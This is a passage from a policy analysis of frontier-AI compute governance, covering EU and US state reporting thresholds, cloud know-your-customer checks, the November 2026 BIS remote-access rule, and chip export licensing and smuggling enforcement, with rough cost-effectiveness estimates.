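| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours for incidents | $3 million per violation | Auditors check compliance, but developers need not state a figure |
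| US voluntary framework (June 2026) | Leading models; criteria unpublished | Early access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | None, as it is voluntary | Unpublished |

The revoked US order required reports on very large computing clusters as well as training runs. Ansari gives the cluster threshold as more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed at their peak 16-bit rate. The order showed that a government could set up such reporting, but nobody tested the reports against a developer that wanted to deceive.

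The EU's rule gives the earliest warning of any reporting rule now in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this includes the planning stage, since developers allocate compute long before a large run ends. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data.

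Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the European market. But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves the other powers for cases where these aren't enough. Outsiders can help the Commission find such cases. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts.

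The three state laws are very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and model reports. A framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

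Most of these documents are due when a developer releases a model, which is too late to affect its training. The main exception is a summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally due every three months. State officials could use it to learn about a dangerous model that the public has never seen. In California the developer can choose a different schedule by writing to the state, while in New York the state's AI office has to agree to it.

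New York's registration form doesn't require a compute figure. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), a company must give its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. But the office can require more information through regulations, so it could probably add a compute figure without a new law.

In all three states, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovers that a foreign government has copied its best model may therefore not have to report the theft as such an incident until someone is hurt, by which time the thief could have been running the model for months.

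Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have no financial interest in the developer and can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. They check whether the company followed its own framework and published what it had to. But only companies covered by the law have to hire an auditor, so no auditor would check a developer's false claim to be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

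The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in rented chips in 2024. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 1.4% of that. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million. In New York, damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

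None of the three laws creates a system for approving training runs, and their main sanction is a fine. The federal government has acted more forcefully, although its framework is voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers couldn't tell from public documents what would lead officials to intervene.

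### How many developers, and at what cost

The laws place their heaviest duties on only a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this is a main advantage of a compute threshold, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year. A reasonable guess is that five to fifteen companies count as large developers under the state laws.

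*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. If ten companies made all 81, they would have to document an average of about eight models each. The paper also forecasts that the number of models above these thresholds will rise by more each year, which could overwhelm a small regulator if the thresholds don't change.

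Governments have published little about what compliance costs these companies. Some of the work would happen even without a reporting law. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and its law lets them meet the reporting duty with the technical documents they publish with new models.

Reporting and audits might cost roughly $55 million a year, less than the 2024 price of a single training run at the threshold. This assumes that each of ten developers employs ten people on compliance at $400,000 a year each and pays $1 million a year for an audit, which comes to $50 million. It also assumes that the regulators need 20 staff at $240,000 a year each, the Congressional Budget Office's assumption for export-control staff, which adds $4.8 million. New York and Illinois charge their running costs to the developers, so taxpayers may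 pay very little of the total.

The budget leaves out the cost of leaks. The states exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from freedom-of-information requests, and companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish. A central file on the most capable unreleased models would still be an attractive target for spies. The damage from one serious theft could exceed the whole compliance budget.

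### Whether compute is a good proxy for risk

A regulator can't test every model, and by the time it has tested one, training is over. Heim and Koessler argue that the regulator needs an initial filter to decide which models to examine, and that training compute is the best one available. Compute is easy to calculate and known before training starts, and cloud companies can confirm it without seeing how a model works. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

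Training compute is admittedly a very crude proxy for danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but each step has exceptions. A very capable model may do little harm if society is well prepared, and some abilities get worse with scale.

Their solution is to make the duty only as strict as the measure is reliable. If companies that cross the threshold only have to report and run tests, including a harmless model wastes a few million dollars at most. If crossing it meant a ban, the same mistake could be enormously expensive. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms. Any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, whether or not anyone has shown that the platform is harmful.

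Hooker thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, partly because small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so they used roughly 7 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fivefold difference. The better model still used less compute, so the example is evidence against compute as a measure of ability, but much weaker evidence than the parameter counts imply. Both models are also below every general threshold in these laws.

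A second objection is that nobody can predict which new abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws are often a poor guide to particular skills, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker adds that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to a threshold meant to mark where danger begins than to one meant to limit how many companies a regulator has to watch. Heim and Koessler treat the level as a trade-off between missing risky models and burdening harmless ones, an approach that doesn't assume a sudden jump in danger at 10²⁶.

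Hooker also worried that thresholds would have no practical effect, because no released model met the American one in 2024. Larger training runs, such as Grok 4's, have since met it, so this objection no longer holds.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a regulator wants to know where a dangerous ability will appear first or where it will spread afterwards. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. Hooker's examples mostly show smaller models catching up with older, larger ones. Both can be true, so a threshold could give good early warning of an ability that helps people make weapons but be nearly useless once anyone can get the same ability from a cheap model. How quickly that happens depends on algorithmic progress,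 which a later section covers.

### Triggers other than compute

Regulators could instead set rules according to what a model can do. An ability to help design a pathogen is much closer to the harm than the number of operations used to train the model. But someone has to test for that ability, usually after training, and the developer can influence the result. A company may be able to lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, whereas using less compute generally makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute to decide which developers must run the tests, and the test results to decide what safeguards they need.

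Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would combine several measures into a risk index and examine the top 5–10% of models each year. If developers released 200 notable models in a year, regulators would examine 10 to 20, a predictable workload. They would also look at models already in use instead of waiting for larger ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar case to policymakers, though Cohere develops models itself and Hooker led its research arm.

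With a moving threshold, a developer wouldn't know whether its model was in the top 5% until it saw what others released that year, so it couldn't reliably notify anyone before training. An index based on released models would also miss models that companies use only internally, which may be the most capable.

Revenue is simpler to verify, because tax authorities and auditors already check it. The state laws use it as a second test, with lighter duties for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, including that of their affiliates. This protects small businesses, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. An investor-funded laboratory with no products could spend billions on training and still be exempt from the requirements for a safety framework, internal risk summaries and the Illinois audit. It would have to report incidents and publish a basic description of any model it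 released. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require additional legislation.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. For a first filter, early and cheap measurement probably matters most, which favours compute. The best addition would be a power like the Commission's to cover individual models that the filter misses.

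### The safety return on reporting

The following estimates are judgements rather than measurements. They are for a law-abiding developer that takes too much risk, the case in which reporting should work best. As in the earlier reporting example, R and p are both 1. The EU's cost is twice the $55 million budget for the states because its lower threshold covers about twice as many models.

| | EU AI Act | Three state laws |
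|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on this compute (S) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a violation in time (D) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chance that someone then stops the harm (A) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Expected benefit | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Yearly cost | $110 million | $55 million |
| Expected benefit per $10 million | 0.0098 | 0.0020 |

The EU gets a higher D because developers must give notice early and the Commission can test models itself. D is still only 0.5 because the Commission relies on the developers' own figures. A is higher because the Commission can have a model withdrawn, but A could easily turn out lower than 0.3 if officials prefer dialogue even in serious cases.

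The EU law does about five times better per dollar than the state laws. If D, A and the costs could each be wrong by a factor of two, a comparison like this is typically wrong by a factor of five or six, so the EU law is probably better value, but this isn't certain. A might also be higher than 0.05 for the states. New York's office can pass reports to other government bodies, and the federal government has shown it will sometimes force a company to withdraw a model. If state reports reliably reached federal officials who would act on them, A might be 0.2, which would remove most of the difference between the EU and the states.

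These laws cover almost none of the risk from barred actors and rival states. The frameworks must describe how a company protects its weights, which may encourage better security, but the laws don't set a minimum standard.

Adding a compute figure to New York's registration form would be an unusually cheap improvement. If it cost $100,000 a year and raised the states' D from 0.30 to 0.33, because officials could compare the figure with a cloud company's bills, the extra benefit would be about 0.001. That is 0.1 per $10 million, around 50 times the average return on the existing state laws. Giving a state official the power to suspend a release would help more in total. If this raised A from 0.05 to 0.2, it would quadruple the benefit, but officials could also delay harmless products, and those delays could cost far more than the paperwork.

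## Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers bill by the hour, so they keep their own records of how much compute a developer rents, even if the developer understates it to a regulator. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks build on these records so that providers can report or refuse the customers the law specifies.

Governments can use these checks to stop foreign adversaries from renting chips that they aren't allowed to buy, which mainly requires knowing where the customer and its owners are based. They can also use them to find anyone, at home or abroad, who is using enough compute to build a dangerous model. For that, they need to know how much compute the customer uses and what safeguards it has. American cloud rules have so far concerned only foreign access, so they do nothing about a careless American developer.

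### How a check works

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted a design from banking. Their full checks apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. The scheme has seven steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors.
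2. **Find its owners.** Under the definition they borrow from US financial rules, an owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider records each owner's nationality, date of birth, home address and identity number, and checks them against government registries.
3. **Ask about the purpose.** The customer gives a general description, plus details of anyone to whom it will sublet the chips.
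4. **Add up its use.** The provider converts chip-hours into FLOP.
5. **Compare the total with the threshold.** Warnings go off at, for example, 50% and 80%.
6. **Escalate.** Warning signs include unclear funding, traffic from a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed. The provider also checks the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that exporters can't freely supply.
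7. **Report or refuse.** The provider reports high-risk customers to the government and cuts off anyone who reaches the threshold without completing the checks.

A customer that ran 32,500 H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days. The warnings would come on days 45 and 72, leaving 18 days after the second to finish the checks. But the provider would usually know much earlier, because customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team.

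A customer can cross the threshold without having trained a very large model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times the compute in its final training run, so a customer with a total of 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained nothing larger than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing the threshold would therefore justify asking the customer questions, but not an automatic ban.

Cloud providers already have most of the data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. It found that customers can fake names, addresses and much other identity information, but can hardly alter the record of which chips they rented and for how long. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks therefore establish how much compute someone used much more reliably than who that person is. Heim and colleagues also warn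 that AI can now generate plausible identity documents. For the few customers near the frontier, they suggest the deeper investigations that banks make of risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners.

Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used the chips for several smaller jobs. Telling training apart from other work needs technical monitoring, which a later section covers.

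Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to domestic developers to catch dangerous use by anyone. A provider could then refuse to host a run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that only approved users have that much compute. Approval could prevent more harm than notification, but officials would need a basis for deciding whom to approve.

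### The unfinished American proposal

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, as a defence against cyberattacks. The 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train very large models. BIS combined the two in its January 2024 proposal, which would have directly affected about 25 main providers.

The proposal covered any service on which customers can run their own software, including free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). A foreign student with one rented server would have had to prove their identity, as would a company with 30,000 chips. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal's scope was incoherent and that it didn't explain what a compliant programme would involve. Heim and colleagues avoid much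 of this problem by limiting their scheme to frontier AI.

Comments on the proposed user identification rule closed in April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. The AI executive order behind part of the proposal was revoked in January 2025.

Since then the US has taken smaller steps. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient uses rigorous KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

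### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced American chips for use in any country, but it could apparently rent them without one. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The contract was reportedly worth $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

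BIS's new rule targets such arrangements. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its central provision, Section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to covered companies. A company is covered if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

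The limit applies to all of a data centre's covered customers combined. Ten Chinese companies with 80 H100s each would put their data centre over the limit, so an operator can't safely ignore its small customers.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describe the rule's many other parts.

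| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Linked data centres | Adds together sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if they are connected only digitally |
| Indirect access | Counts compute that reaches a covered company through an intermediary, or that someone uses to train or supply models for it |
| Change of use | Treats a later switch to prohibited use as a new transfer, for which whoever holds the chips needs a licence |
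| Foreign-made products | Applies however small a share of the product the American parts make up |
| Notice to buyers | Makes sellers who ship without a licence warn buyers that a change of use may require one |
| Individual notices | Lets BIS tell a company that particular shipments need a licence |
| Existing services | Gives operators already above the line 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence |
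| Recommender systems | Exempts compute used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, if the exporter reports it |
| Five countries | Requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use |
| Chip factories | Requires a licence to export some advanced chips made for unapproved designers, and leaves factories fewer ways to show that a chip is uncontrolled |
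| AI Diffusion Rule | Repeals the worldwide licensing system of January 2025, including its control on model weights |

In the five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent don't need the licence if the seller sends BIS monthly reports. The reports must name the parties and give the type, power and number of chips.

The know-your-customer (KYC) duty comes from the word "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a chip seller must obtain evidence of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains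 that sellers must now know their customers' customers. Foreign operators therefore have a strong reason to keep good records, because without them they may be unable to buy more chips.

The exemption for recommender systems mainly helps online retailers and social media companies. It doesn't cover systems that generate new content, but the same chips can do both jobs. The exemption therefore depends on somebody checking that the customer hasn't switched to training a language model.

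### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Exceeding the limit takes at least 758 H100s.

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At 40% of peak speed, the chips achieve 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the time to reach the EU's threshold is:

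**10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days**

The same calculation gives the time for other amounts of training:

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological models in the revoked US order | 10²³ | 4 days |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10²³ | 27 days |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 386 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Threshold in US state laws | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
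| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Even so, nobody could train a frontier model in a useful time while staying below the limit at one data centre. INF Tech's chips had about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit, and could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in about 56 days.

The rule does little about harms that need less compute. Without exceeding the limit, a covered company could train a specialised biological model in a few days, fine-tune a large model released by someone else, or run a stolen model. If 758 H100s achieved 10% of peak speed when running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they could generate about 93,000 tokens per second, enough for more than 1,800 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

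WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice as much without a licence. The complaint is fair as it applies to ordinary businesses, but customers could much more easily evade a limit close to the size of a frontier cluster by splitting their orders.

### Splitting orders and hiding owners

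A customer can stay below the BIS limit by renting compute from several providers, because the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to everything one customer rents. Bank customers do something similar when they split large deposits to avoid reports to the government, a practice called structuring. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a covered company would need to rent just under the limit from each of about five unrelated operators. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need 43.

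Data centres might count as linked if a customer connects them for one training run, because the definition includes digital links. But an operator that sees only its own part may not know about the other data centres, and the licence requirement depends on what the operator knows. Slow connections between distant sites would also make the customer's training less efficient.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among providers is hard if the threshold is set slightly above today's largest runs. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute, so its developer would have to find more than ten large providers. This argument holds for a run ten times the threshold, but a run 50% above it needs only two providers. The customer could train the model partly with one, then move it to the other. To detect this, providers have to track how fast a customer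 uses compute as well as the total.

Cloud providers would also have to compare customers. Egan and Heim worry that American antitrust law might restrict competitors from sharing this information, although regulators have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be a problem. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It wouldn't help if a customer used a different company name with each provider, unless the providers also compared the companies' owners.

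Shell companies are therefore probably the more serious weakness. Under a 25% ownership test, five partners who each hold 20% all go unidentified unless one has substantial control. BIS expects records of any direct or indirect ownership or control, which is stricter, but those records depend on corporate registries and documents the customer supplies.

The incentive to cheat is large. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally but $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The $2.2 million difference per rack would pay for many shell companies.

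Banking also shows how much such rules depend on enforcement. American regulators didn't enforce the bank reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim report that filings rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, although customers became more evasive.

### Foreign clouds and private data centres

Strict checks in one country may send customers to another. Egan and Heim therefore want an international body for compute like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The BIS rule puts more pressure on foreign providers because it applies to the chips wherever they are. A cloud company in Europe or Malaysia needs a licence if it uses chips under US export controls, but one that uses only Chinese chips from Chinese factories may not need one.

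The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but BIS doesn't appear to have finalised it. A Chinese company that wants to rent 2,000 chips may therefore face tighter controls in Malaysia than in Virginia.

KYC checks can't independently verify a developer that owns its data centres, because the provider and the customer are the same company. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models. Close financial ties between a cloud company and a developer create a similar problem, since both profit from faster progress. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, official inspections and licences for the providers themselves. These would cost more than a KYC scheme, but exempting private data centres would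 encourage large developers to build their own.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity isn't subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company sends the user the results of a computation but doesn't send the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still waiting in the Senate in November, and it will have to be reintroduced if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

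WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. The rule is meant to work without that power by regulating the hardware. Export law already restricts goods according to their end use, which is a reasonable basis for controlling new shipments but a weaker one for controlling chips already in a foreign data centre, where only the customer's data moves. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would give relief from.

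Operators that ignore the deadline may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This could give BIS considerable influence even if a court limited its power over existing chips, because an operator that plans to expand can't easily risk losing its supplier.

BIS also says that an older rule has required a licence since 2023 if a covered company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's compute. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and many operators probably relied on the earlier advice. The threat of penalties for old contracts may make operators less willing to share the customer records that the new rule depends on.

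### Costs and Nvidia's own limit

Financial firms in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checking only the customers who train the largest AI models should cost a tiny fraction of that, because banks must check millions of people and only a few companies train such models. The BIS rule is more burdensome than a scheme limited to those companies because its limit is so low. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them cost about $13 million a year, which many businesses with no interest in frontier AI could spend.

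Lost business may cost cloud providers more than the paperwork. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Nvidia had told data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from customers outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* says operators would have to track the Chinese share of their sales. The condition reportedly applies worldwide but only to future contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff told operators about it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. A cloud company in Singapore told reporters it was struggling to find enough other international customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that partners must also join Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status.

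A percentage is a poor measure of danger. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's condition, even though that is about 65 times the BIS limit. An operator with 700 H100s and only Chinese customers would fail Nvidia's condition but stay below the BIS limit. Nvidia's condition resembles the 50% test in BIS's older rule, so it may be intended to reduce Nvidia's legal risk.

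### Privacy

Cloud companies sell confidentiality, and some of their services make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim argue that KYC checks don't require seeing that data, because billing records are enough to calculate total compute. Their argument is convincing for the compute figure, but the provider would also hold the home addresses and identity numbers of its customers' owners, which would be valuable to thieves and intelligence services.

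Foreign customers have additional reasons for concern. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues also cite US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest two safeguards. Providers could report a customer to its own government if that government is an ally, and they could disclose records only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The second safeguard would protect most customers, but it would make it harder for officials to notice an order split among several providers.

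### The safety return on customer checks

The estimates below are judgements, with R and p equal to 1. They compare the BIS rule with two possible additions: similar checks on foreign customers in American data centres, and using cloud records to verify what developers report under the EU's AI Act. The first two measures concern barred actors, and the third concerns law-abiding developers that take too much risk.

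| | BIS rule | Checks in US data centres | Cloud records for EU reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on this compute (S) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a violation in time (D) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 more than now |
| Chance that someone then stops the harm (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected benefit | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
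| Yearly cost | $152 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Expected benefit per $10 million | 0.0024 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

S is only 0.3 for barred actors because they can also use smuggled or Chinese-made chips. For the BIS rule, D accounts for weak ownership checks and A accounts for the legal dispute. Cloud records cover about half of the compute that EU reporting covers, because the rest is in developers' own data centres.

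The cost estimate for the BIS rule assumes that 200 companies each spend $250,000 on compliance. It also assumes that operators lose $1 billion of Chinese business, equal to ten contracts the size of INF Tech's, on which they would have made a 10% profit. Ten officials add $2.4 million. The estimate for each addition to the rule assumes that 25 providers each spend $400,000, plus the cost of ten officials.

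Both additions appear to give about four times as much safety per dollar as the BIS rule, but the guesses are too rough for a fourfold difference to be reliable. The comparison between barred actors and careless developers also depends on which group is more dangerous. The two additions would cost less together than separately, because the same staff could check a customer's owners and add up its compute.

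Passing the Remote Access Security Act looks like the best bargain. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the earlier version would cost $8 million, or less than $1.5 million a year. If legal certainty raised the BIS rule's A from 0.5 to 0.6, the extra benefit would be about 0.007, or nearly 0.05 per $10 million. That is about 20 times the rule's average return, if BIS keeps the rule as it is and doesn't use the new power to impose much broader duties.

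## Export licences, inspections and action against smuggling

The remote-access rule is the newest part of a system that mainly controls who can own AI chips. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to ship the most advanced American chips to China. BIS uses paperwork, inspections and prosecutions to stop unlicensed shipments, but smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of China's AI compute.

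### From licence to penalty

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on its speed. Under rules from October 2023, the main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay outside the rules. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the United States extended the licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

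BIS then loosened its policy. Since January 2026, it has considered applications case by case for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Companies asked to send 3.4 million of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although both are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed companies. Few of the chips had arrived by July, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

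An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so BIS approved more compute in six months than smugglers had probably moved by the end of 2025. One change in licensing policy can therefore outweigh years of work by inspectors. Congress may soon reverse this change. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would block sales of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

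For sales to other countries, the seller may ask the buyer to sign a statement that names the end user and promises not to send the chips to China. A signature is easy to fake, and in one case it took further checks to stop the sale. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The buyer certified that the servers weren't going to China. During a compliance review, he asked the seller to copy two associates into the emails, and the seller noticed that one of them had a company in China. The sale fell through after the chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user.

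After shipment, BIS's export control officers can visit the buyer to check whether the goods are where they should be. If an officer can't complete the check, BIS can add the buyer to its Unverified List, which restricts the use of licence exceptions and requires extra records (Kurland 2024, Senate testimony). Adding the buyer to the Entity List is a stronger sanction.

Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to show the manufacturer's auditors. They later prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department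 inspection, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

Counting boxes is a poor way to detect replica servers, but an inspector could find them by switching on a random sample. If a tenth of the servers were replicas, a sample of 30 would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one.

Criminal violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, gives the maximum civil fine as twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and tells Congress that this is too low. Black-market prices from October 2026 support that view. A smuggler could then make $2.2 million by selling one rack of B300 chips in China for $2.8 million. If the authorities caught a quarter of such deals and fined each one twice the sale price, the fines would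 average $1.4 million across all deals. Smuggling would still be profitable, so deterrence depends on prison, confiscation and the loss of American suppliers.

### What BIS can afford

BIS received $235 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions that year. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler, who heads the agency, asked Congress to raise these to $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. Kessler also wanted to increase the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

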